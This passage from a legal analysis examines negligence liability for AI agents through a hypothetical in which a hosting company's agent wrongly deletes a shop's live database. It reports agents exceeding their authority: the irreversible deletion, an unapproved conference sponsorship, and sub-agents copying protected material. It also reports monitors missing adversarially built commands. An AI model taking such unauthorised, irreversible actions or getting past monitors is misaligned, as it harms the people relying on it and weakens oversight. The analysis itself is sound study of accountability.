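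Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If the hosting company's engineers must fill in a long form to refuse a deletion but need only one click to approve it, the company is partly responsible for a low number of refusals.

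Staffing is the simplest record to check. The narrower review takes 160 hours a year, so an engineer with two hours a week for it has about a third less time than needed. The amount of review needed can also change with the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

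Many companies would have little evidence to give a court that their human oversight worked. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Automated monitors

Software can check all 96,000 actions without fatigue. In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding their reviews would have raised the total to only 89.6%. A hurried person approving every action is a poor backup for such a monitor. The company would do better to have the monitor screen routine actions and save its engineers' time for the irreversible ones.

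But monitors have weaknesses too. When the safety firm Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's monitor with examples built to defeat it, the monitor missed 12% of them. Improvements cut the miss rate to 7%. Outside testing in 2026 found gaps in one AI laboratory's monitoring of its own agents. A monitor may also make the same mistake as the agent. If both assume that a name ending in "old" marks an unwanted copy, the monitor will approve a deletion it should block. The hosting company should therefore test its monitor with the same planted errors it gives its engineers, and record the two sets of results separately.

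Anthropic presents its automated check as safer than typical human approval, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Permanently deleting a customer's database is such a change.

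## Do laws, standards and common practice set the level of care?

The hosting company can help its case by showing that its competitors ran their agents in the same way, or that it followed a published standard, but this evidence seldom settles whether it took reasonable care. Breaking a safety law is more serious, and can be enough to prove carelessness.

### Common practice

Judge Hand wrote the leading American decision on common practice, *The T.J. Hooper*, in 1932. In 1928, the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, and other tugs that received them took shelter. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their own radio sets, which did not work. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and neither had most of its competitors.

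Hand held the owner liable anyway, noting that a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable. He wrote that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but that courts have the last word because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

A one-week delay before permanent deletion resembles the tug's radio. It costs little, and Railway already had a shorter delay on its website before the PocketOS accident. Even if the hosting company proved that no competitor used a delay, jurors could find the company careless. Common practice is stronger evidence against a company that falls below it than for one that follows it. If most hosts delay deletions, this one would struggle to argue that a delay is impractical, though it could show that separate backups protected the data equally well.

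Companies that deploy agents can point to little settled practice, and some existing practice is poor. Few of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. A company that kept no logs could truthfully tell a jury that this was typical and still lose the case.

### Breaking a safety statute, and obeying one

Under the American doctrine of *negligence per se*, breaking a safety statute without an excuse counts as a breach of the standard of care. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man was driving a buggy at night without the lights New York law required when he died in a collision with a car. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that leaving off the lights was "negligence in itself", so the jury could not treat it as reasonable. Whether the missing lights caused the collision was a separate issue.

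The statute must be meant to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the sheep's owner lost the case because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading between animals.

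States vary in how much weight they give to a violation. California presumes negligence and lets the defendant rebut the presumption, while some states treat certain violations only as evidence of negligence. English law has a separate claim for breach of statutory duty, available only where Parliament meant to let private people sue.

Obeying a statute has a weaker legal effect than violating one. The Restatement (Third) treats compliance as evidence of care, but lets a jury find that a reasonable company would have done more, because statutes often set only minimums and legislatures cannot anticipate every situation. Compliance is most persuasive when the statute addressed the very precaution in dispute and no unusual circumstances called for more.

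Most AI rules existing in December 2026 would do little to settle the dispute over the shop's database, because they were voluntary, covered other harms, or had not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it asks of a deployer | What compliance would show about the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Supervise high-risk systems, monitor them and keep logs | Who supervised the agent and what they could do |
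| Texas AI act | In force since January 1, 2026 | Avoid certain intentional misuses | Almost nothing |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Give notice, keep records and offer human review of certain decisions about people | Almost nothing |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Identify, measure and manage risks | Which risks the company had considered |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification available | Run a documented system for managing AI | The company had a process that an auditor accepted |

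### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also check that any input data they control is suitable, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, report serious incidents, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

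These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems built into regulated products as safety components, it is August 2, 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 26, but it requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on it.

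The duty in Article 4 already applies to deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support" the development of that literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level. A training record would satisfy much of this duty, but it would not show that the engineer who approved a deletion understood what she was approving.

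Even after 2027, Article 26 will probably not cover the hosting company's agent. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the amendment excludes systems used solely for purposes such as service efficiency and automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that frees storage for online shops is almost certainly outside the list, but one that maintains hospital records in a critical data centre might not be.

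If Article 26 applies, its effect on a claim for damages will depend on national law. German law, for example, imposes liability for carelessly breaking a statute meant to protect other people, but it is unsettled whether Article 26 is such a statute. Although the duty has been postponed, a claimant can already cite the article as evidence that the precautions were known and practical. These include training supervisors and giving them the authority to stop the system, and the need for both was just as foreseeable after the postponement.

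### Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's profile for generative AI, which the act names.

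This credit protects the company only against state penalties, not against a customer's negligence claim. The act also does not prohibit accidental deletions, so the shop could not use it to prove negligence per se, and the company would gain little by showing that it had complied.

Colorado's 2024 AI act required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with risk programmes and yearly impact assessments, and treated the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks. In May 2026, after the AI developer xAI filed a federal lawsuit that the Justice Department joined, the state replaced the act with a law that drops all three requirements, as Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) report in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives companies no credit for following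 either framework. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The replacement covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. The deployer must tell people that it uses the technology, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and keep records for three years. It must also let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for human review. The statute does not apply to the hosting company's agent, because freeing storage involves no such decision.

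A lender whose agent wrongly rejects a mortgage application could not ignore the statute. But complying with it would not protect the lender from other claims, because the statute says compliance is no defence to a breach of any other law. Like California's section 1714.46, it also prevents a company from using the technology itself as an excuse. It is less clear whether a violation would help the applicant. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the statute creates no new private right to sue, but it preserves existing remedies. The applicant could argue that negligence per se is one of those remedies, and the lender could answer that this would let private parties enforce the statute indirectly.

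A claimant in an ordinary negligence case, even outside Colorado, could cite the statute's definition of "meaningful human review" as a legislature's view of what real review involves. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, have enough information to understand the output, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's answer. An engineer who sees only a command and has 30 seconds to approve it would not meet this definition.

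### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: assigning responsibility within the organisation (*govern*), identifying how the organisation uses a system and what could go wrong (*map*), assessing those risks (*measure*), and deciding what to do about them (*manage*). The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so two database hosts could both follow it even if one delays deletions for a week and the other lets its agent delete data immediately.

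ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its requirements include an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting problems. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate applies to the management system within a stated scope, which might include the hosting company's customer-service chatbot but not its database agent. Even if the scope includes the agent, the auditor has not certified that the agent is safe.

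The work a company did under a framework is better evidence of care than the claim that it followed one. Suppose the company used the NIST framework and recorded, two months before the accident, that the agent might mistake a renamed database for an old copy. Suppose the record also includes tests of this risk and a decision to hold deletions for a week. That would show the company took care over the same danger that caused the loss.

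### How English law would judge reasonable care

On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published its final legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) finds the position largely unchanged from the draft published six months earlier. The statement does not bind any court, but it could be influential, since the High Court relied on the taskforce's earlier statement on cryptoassets within weeks of its publication.

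The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) sees no need for a special standard of care for AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from a system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" support describing the harm in general terms, which would make it harder for the hosting company to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

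The taskforce was applying ordinary negligence law, so a company that took reasonable precautions would still have a defence, even though that sentence, read alone, comes close to strict liability. The taskforce thinks liability depends largely on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how much supervision it had or should have had. It also thinks that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more exposed to liability than companies that build general-purpose models. On that view, the hosting company is more exposed than the developer of its agent's model.

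English courts give common practice more weight when they judge professionals. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did as proper. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that the test still applies when clinicians use AI. Judges can reject a practice that has no logical basis, but this is harder for a claimant to prove than what Hand's rule requires. A new use of agents may not yet have the support of a responsible body of opinion, in which case the test offers the defendant little protection.

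What counts as reasonable skill also changes over time, as Slaughter and May note in *New statement on liability for AI harms*. The taskforce thinks a lawyer could even be liable for not using AI, if a reasonably careful lawyer would have used it for the task. Within a few years, a profession could therefore go from having to justify using AI to having to justify not using it.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

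The taskforce leaves courts to work out the details case by case. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a more specific test, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. In his account, people who cooperate have plans that fit together, adjust to one another, and share an understanding of what they are doing. An AI agent can imitate this well enough that its user stops checking, even while it works toward something the user never agreed to.

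Under Yao's *Reasonable Agent Standard*, a system meets the standard of care if its design enforces the conditions of real cooperation. Enforcing them requires four design commitments.

| Commitment | What the system must do | In the hosting company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint verification gates | Describe any high-risk action and get confirmation first | Name the customer and the database before deleting it permanently |
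| Epistemic transparency | Show its sources and its uncertainty when a person may rely on it | Disclose that "unused" rests on one ten-minute check |
| Runtime grounding | Check during the work that it is still pursuing the user's goal | Ask again before going beyond the storage it was told to free |
| Forensic logging | Keep tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals | Show what the agent checked and who approved the deletion |

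High-risk actions are those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences. Yao's example is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He had authorised the goal but not the sponsorship. Coding tools already ask for approval before technically risky steps such as running a command, and Yao wants similar checks before steps that carry financial or legal risk.

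The main change would be that jurors decide whether the system had certain features, rather than weigh the burden of a precaution against the expected loss. An expert could check for those features in the system's code, interface and logs. Missing logs would count against whoever controlled the logging. The change would make trials more predictable, especially when nobody knows how often an agent fails.

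But a company may have these features and still find that they don't work. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through, and Yao accepts that users may get used to confirming everything. A court would still have to decide whether the confirmation was informative and whether the checks were proportionate to the danger. The four commitments also leave out backups, which are probably the best protection the hosting company could buy.

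The standard applies mainly to developers, although Yao would also hold deployers responsible for the permissions and logging they control. Yao would let a user who knowingly turns on an autonomous mode bear more of the blame. That suits the case of the man with the Davos agent, who was risking his own money, but it fits the hosting company less well because an engineer who turns off confirmations risks the shop's data.

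### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way to organise evidence rather than a list of features. A court would examine three observable characteristics of an AI system. Its goal-directedness would stand in for intent, its predictive processing for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. This is meant to trace harm to the human choices behind the system without treating the AI as a person. A diagram of the people, companies and AI systems involved would help the court divide responsibility among them.

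In one of the proposal's examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's instruction was lawful, and no person chose to copy anything. Under the proposal, the court could use the way the system pursued its goal, and the safeguards it had, as evidence about the people who built, adapted and deployed it.

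This framework would make the agent's permissions, approval steps and deletion delay central evidence of the hosting company's care. Courts can already consider this evidence, so the framework would change how much weight they give it and how they assess it. It would help most when several companies built parts of the system and each blames another.

A court can't tell how much safety architecture is enough just by examining it. The judge or jury would still need the Hand formula, common practice or expert evidence to decide that. Some of a company's precautions, such as staffing the night shift or practising data recovery, lie outside the system, and a court that looked only at the architecture would miss them. The court could also wrongly give a deployer credit for safeguards that the model's developer had built and the deployer had never checked.

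### What insurers ask for

Insurers can change what companies do without waiting for a court. They can exclude AI losses from a policy, charge more for risky systems, or require particular safeguards. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Other insurers offer cover for AI liability. Yao cites a product for small businesses that HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced in March 2026.

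An exclusion does not change the standard of care, but it means the company must pay for an accident itself, and if it cannot, the victim goes unpaid. A broad enough exclusion could apply to the hosting company's agent even though nobody would call database maintenance an AI product. The company therefore needs to check whether its policies cover an agent's mistakes before it gives the agent permission to delete data. Clyde & Co similarly advise insurers to consider how their policy wording deals with AI.

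Insurance conditions have a more direct effect. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics maker, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides later agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could ask similar questions about agents, such as whether they can access a company's backups. Yao suggests that insurers could use logs and built-in safeguards to set premiums, and warns that cover without such terms could make companies less careful.

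If insurers require the same safeguard of every database host, it soon becomes common practice, and a customer can then use it as evidence against a host that lacks it. But insurers' forms can be crude, and might require the $40,000 review system even of a host with good backups. By the earlier figures, the system would prevent another $9,000 a year in expected losses for that host. The host could still argue that reasonable care did not require the system, since common practice can also demand too much. Under American evidence rules, however, a claimant generally cannot use the fact that a company had liability insurance to prove that it was careless.

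### The case for and against safe harbours

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Texas's AI act contains a narrow one. Ohio has had a broader one for cybersecurity since 2018. It gives a company a defence to tort claims over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The company must prove that it conformed, and the requirements depend partly on its size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. An agent that deletes a database by mistake has not caused a data breach as Ohio defines it, so even Ohio's safe harbour would not protect the hosting company.

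Supporters of a similar rule for agents can argue that the hosting company knows little about what a jury will expect. With a published list of conditions, it would know what to buy. A safe harbour could also weaken the incentive to avoid looking for failures. If a company has to keep its test results to qualify for protection, those results become useful to it in court.

The objection to a safe harbour is that companies will do only what its list of conditions requires. PocketOS had a written rule against guessing, which would have satisfied a condition that agents have written rules, but the agent still deleted the database. When a company meets the conditions and its precautions are still inadequate, the customer bears the loss. If Congress had given tug owners a safe harbour in 1928 based on the equipment tugs usually carried, the owner of the *Hooper* would have escaped liability for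 lacking a radio.

Official lists also go out of date, and agents change faster than most technologies. The EU's standards were late enough to delay the law that depended on them. The NIST profile named in the Texas act was published in 2024. None of its twelve risk categories is specifically about an agent that does damage through its tools, so a company could follow the profile closely without ever considering whether its agent can reach the backups.

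Both sides have a point, and what the rule requires matters more than what it is called. Protecting companies that follow a general process, such as ISO/IEC 42001, would give them certainty but leave the people they harm worse off, because the process does not require any particular precaution. A *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care would be easier to defend if the company had to show that specific safeguards worked, for example by pointing to a refused deletion and a successful restore from the past three months. The shop could still rebut the presumption by proving that the company knew of a danger these requirements did not cover.

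Such a rule would also need frequent updating. Ohio gives companies up to a year to adapt when a framework changes. That long may be reasonable for a password policy, but a company can replace the model behind an agent several times in that time.

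## How would fault be proved and divided in court?

Suppose the online shop sues over its deleted database. It has lost $5 million, no usable backup exists, and its contract with the hosting company does not cap the company's liability. Assume too that the court treats the lost data as damaged property, so the restriction on purely financial loss does not bar the shop's negligence claim. The shop would probably also sue the hosting company for breach of contract, but it has no contract with the developer, so it would have to sue the developer for negligence.

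### From the complaint to the trial

The shop does not have to know whose mistake mattered most before it sues. Claimants can sue every company in the chain and use discovery to find out who made the decisions and controlled the risk (Och 2026, *Negligence & AI*). *Discovery* is the American pre-trial stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. English courts have a narrower version called disclosure.

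The shop must prove that each element of negligence is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. The hosting company normally has to prove any defences it raises.

| Issue | Who must prove it | Documents likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| The company left out a reasonable precaution | The shop | Access settings, risk assessments, price quotes for safeguards |
| The precaution would probably have prevented the loss | The shop | The agent's log, backup records, reruns of the task |
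| The size of the loss | The shop | Sales records, the cost of rebuilding the data |
| The shop was careless too | The hosting company | Warnings the shop received, the shop's own backups |
| The developer or the user shares the blame | Usually the hosting company | The system card, update notices, the user's instructions to the agent |

The company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and much of what it prepares for the lawsuit. It cannot protect an ordinary pre-launch risk assessment by sending a copy to a lawyer. If its lawyers commission an investigation after the accident, the report may be protected, but the logs it draws on are not.

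### What the experts would be asked

Few jurors could make sense of an agent's log without help, so the parties would call experts to explain what the agent did, what a careful database host would have done, whether that would have saved the data, and what the data was worth. In federal court, a judge admits an expert's opinion only if the expert is qualified, the method is reliable, and the testimony would help the jury.

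*Benavides v. Tesla*, which a Miami jury decided in 2025, shows how this works when a person was supervising an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. McGee had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles per hour, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

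When a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot recorded a "strikeout" and switched off for the rest of the drive. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash.

The claimants' expert, Alan Moore, used the car's logs to argue that a one-week lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that a lockout would also have changed when the earlier strikeouts happened, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off on the day of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom called Tesla's argument persuasive but let the jury hear Moore, because the law requires an expert to be reliable rather than certain (*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*,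 U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025).

Moore also argued that the threat of losing Autopilot for a week would probably have made McGee pay attention, because he used it for at least 84% of his driving time and took an average of two and a half minutes to reset it. Tesla said there was no evidence that a lockout would change drivers' behaviour. Bloom replied that Tesla had since introduced a lockout.

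### Would the missing precaution have prevented the loss?

A claim fails if nobody can show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. One father sued over the lack of a fire retardant in a Tesla's batteries after his teenage child died in a crash. He lost because there was no evidence that the retardant would have saved the teenager (Konnath, 2025, *11th Circ. Declines To Disturb Tesla Crash Suit Dismissal*).

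For the hosting company, the difficulty depends on when the precaution would have taken effect. Some precautions, such as a one-week delay on deletions, take effect after the agent has decided what to do. The log contains the agent's delete command, so an engineer can send the same command to a copy of the system with that delay and see whether the data survives, without having to predict the agent's behaviour.

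Other precautions, such as a label that marks live databases, work by changing what the agent decides. To test one, an expert has to run the agent again, and it may do something different each time. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a small early difference can lead to a different plan. The data may also have changed since the accident, and the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model.

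The expert can still give a statistical answer. Suppose she rebuilds the situation and runs the agent 200 times without the label and 200 times with it. The agent deletes the database 60 times without the label and 24 times with it.

(60 − 24) / 60 = 60%

On these figures, the label would have prevented at least 60% of the deletions, so it would probably have prevented this one. If the label had cut the number only to 36, the figure would be 40%, and the shop would need other evidence. Courts have used similar reasoning in cases about toxic chemicals, where claimants often try to show that exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease.

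The company's expert could object that the sample is small. With 200 runs of each kind, the 95% range for that 60% is about 38% to 74%. This is a fair point for the jury to weigh, but the shop does not need 95% confidence. The expert could also make a weaker objection, that the agent left the database intact in 140 of the 200 runs without the label. But the agent did delete the shop's database, so the relevant runs are those in which it did the same.

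The reruns also have to resemble the accident. Tesla's expert tested whether other makers' cars would have warned the driver or braked. Bloom excluded his daytime tests, in which cars approached the back of a target at 25 miles per hour. She allowed his night tests, in which cars approached the side of a parked vehicle at about 60 miles per hour, even though some details differed from the crash. A judge might likewise exclude reruns of the hosting company's agent that left out the nightly maintenance, because the maintenance was why the agent found no connections to the database.

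Herbosch compares the causation problem in AI cases to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether proper treatment would have helped. Many American states let a patient recover for a lost chance of a better outcome. If the shop's only complaint were the lack of a reviewer with a 14% chance of catching the deletion, it would recover 14% of $5 million, or $700,000, under such a rule, instead of nothing. Courts have mostly confined that rule to medicine, and English courts have rejected it even for medical injuries. The shop would have a much better case if it relied on the missing backup.

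### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Sometimes a claimant can prove carelessness without identifying the careless act. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window onto a man in the street. Barrels seldom fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so he did not have to show who had let go of it. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Traditionally, it has three conditions:

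- Accidents of this kind do not ordinarily happen without carelessness.
- The defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the accident.
- The claimant did not contribute to it.

The rarity of an accident is not enough to prove fault, because careful companies have rare accidents too. Suppose 1,000 hosting companies each give the same agent 8,000 tasks a year, and the agent deletes a live database once in every 200,000 tasks. Suppose also that 900 of the companies keep separate backups that save 95% of deleted databases, and the other 100 carelessly keep none.

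| In one year | 900 careful hosts | 100 careless hosts | Careless hosts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live databases deleted | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| Databases lost permanently | 1.8 | 4 | 69% |

The deletion alone is therefore poor evidence that the host was careless, since nine in ten deletions happen to careful hosts. The permanent loss of every copy is much better evidence, so the shop should ask the jury to infer carelessness from that loss and not from the agent's mistake.

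Basing the claim on the backups also makes control easier to prove. The developer and the hosting company both influenced what the agent did, but the company alone was responsible for the backups. The Restatement (Third) no longer requires exclusive control. The test is now whether such accidents usually result from negligence by the type of company being sued.

In most states, the inference allows jurors to find negligence but doesn't require them to, and the claimant still has the burden of proof. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* describes a case in which a motorcycle tipped over and injured a passenger. The trial judge told jurors they could infer that the rider was negligent unless he proved otherwise, and the appeal court ordered a new trial. Some courts refuse to allow the inference when there is direct evidence of what happened. A well-kept log will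 often provide that evidence, so the inference matters most when the log is missing.

### What the logs must contain

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and full instructions | Which system acted, and on what instructions |
| Everything the agent read, including results from its tools | Whether the database looked unused |
| Every command, with its time and credentials | What the agent did, and which permission allowed it |
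| Approval requests exactly as the reviewer saw them | Whether an attentive person could have noticed the mistake |
| Alerts, refused requests and staff responses | What the company knew, and when |
| The condition of the backups that day | What a better precaution would have saved |

A transcript of the agent's messages covers very little of this. The company should also keep the records where the agent cannot alter them.

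American law requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so the hosting company should stop any automatic deletion of logs as soon as it learns that the shop's database is gone. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if a company loses electronic evidence because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence can't be replaced. A judge can then order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, or enter judgment against the company, only if it intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

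A company that never kept logs has not broken that rule, because it had nothing to preserve. But the shop could argue that running such an agent without logs was itself careless. The company would also have little evidence to support its own account.

Even a company with good records has to be able to find them. After a serious crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a package of Autopilot data. Tesla told the *Benavides* claimants that it had not received one from McGee's car. Their experts recovered the data from the car's computer and discovered that the car had sent it, so Tesla had it all along. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but had not hidden the data deliberately. She refused to decide the case against Tesla on that ground but ordered it to pay the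 claimants' related legal and expert costs.

The episode may have harmed Tesla beyond those fees. The jury heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data, and Tesla (2025) later sought a new trial partly because it considered the evidence about the data prejudicial.

Tesla faced harsher treatment in a separate Florida case about another fatal crash. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that a state judge sanctioned the company for repeatedly failing to produce test documents and then supplying them in a "virtually useless" format. A flyingpenguin blog post, *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, reports that another judge later recommended a jury instruction that would count against Tesla, and that Tesla denied intentionally withholding anything.

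### Internal risk reports

Och warns that claimants can present a company's written policies and public statements about best practice as the standard it should have met. Suppose the hosting company's policy requires a practice restore every month, and the company did two last year. The policy does not bind the court, since a company may aim higher than the law requires, but jurors will want to know why the company ignored its own rule. Och recommends policies that are realistic, match the level of risk, and can be shown to describe what staff do.

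A risk report can also affect how jurors divide the blame. If the hosting company had discovered that the agent mistook renamed databases for old copies and reported this to the developer, and the developer had done nothing, the report would increase the developer's share. It could also increase the hosting company's share if that company had done nothing about the danger itself.

### Dividing a $5 million loss

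Under *comparative fault*, the jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault. The Restatement (Third) directs jurors to consider how risky each party's conduct was, what the party knew about the danger, and how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm. When an AI agent is involved, these factors depend mostly on what each party knew and controlled.

Suppose the jury assigns these shares:

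- **Developer, 30%.** It knew that the model confused renamed databases with old copies, and left this out of the system card.
- **Hosting company, 60%.** It gave the agent delete rights over live databases and kept no usable backup.
- **User, 10%.** A freelance engineer told the agent to free the space and ignored a warning on her screen.

If the engineer were an employee, the hosting company would normally be liable for her 10% as well.

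The developer is bankrupt by the time of the judgment and can pay nothing. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share, so the shop loses the developer's $1.5 million. Under *joint and several liability*, the shop can collect the full $5 million from any of the three, and any defendant that pays more than its share can seek *contribution* from the others. Some states then divide a bankrupt party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, here six to one.

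| Rule | Hosting company pays | Engineer pays | Shop goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Joint liability, with the company left to bear the developer's share | $4.5 million | $0.5 million | $0 |
| Joint liability, with the developer's share divided | $4.29 million | $0.71 million | $0 |

Florida mostly uses several liability. Texas makes a defendant jointly liable if its share is above 50%, so the hosting company would have to cover the developer's share there. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as lost sales, but not for pain and suffering. In England, the defendants would be jointly liable and could claim contributions from each other.

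If the shop was careless too, for instance by ignoring advice to keep its own copy, its compensation would normally fall in proportion to its share of the fault. Most states reject the claim once the claimant's share reaches or passes half, and a few reject it if the claimant was careless at all.

### What a contract can shift

The companies may have agreed in advance to divide the cost differently. Suppose the developer is solvent and the hosting company has paid the shop the full $5 million. The hosting company could ordinarily recover $1.5 million from the developer, but if their contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, say $100,000, it might recover only that. An *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses, could shift the cost to either company.

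None of this reduces an injured outsider's claim. The clinic's patient, harmed because the agent deleted the record of her drug allergy, did not sign either contract, so the hosting company cannot use a cap in its contract with the clinic or the developer to limit what it owes her. It has to pay her first and then seek reimbursement under any indemnity, which is worth nothing if the company that gave it is bankrupt.

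A contract can still affect her claim indirectly. If the clinic had agreed to keep its own backups, the hosting company could cite that agreement as evidence that the clinic controlled the missing precaution. The jury might then give the clinic part of the blame.

A contractual limit on liability does not always bind the customer who signed it. English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and it lets a business exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable. Many American courts refuse to enforce such terms when the company was grossly negligent.

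### The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Jurors could assign McGee a share of the fault even though he had settled with the claimants and was not a defendant.

The jury set compensation at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed only its one-third share, about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, Fortune (2025) reported.

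A company therefore cannot count on a careless human supervisor to take all the blame. McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, and Tesla argued that he alone caused the crash. But Tesla's system had recorded his repeated misuse of Autopilot, and Tesla had not significantly restricted his access. McGee's 67% share of the fault would have mattered more if he had sued for his own injuries, because in most states a driver with that share would recover nothing.

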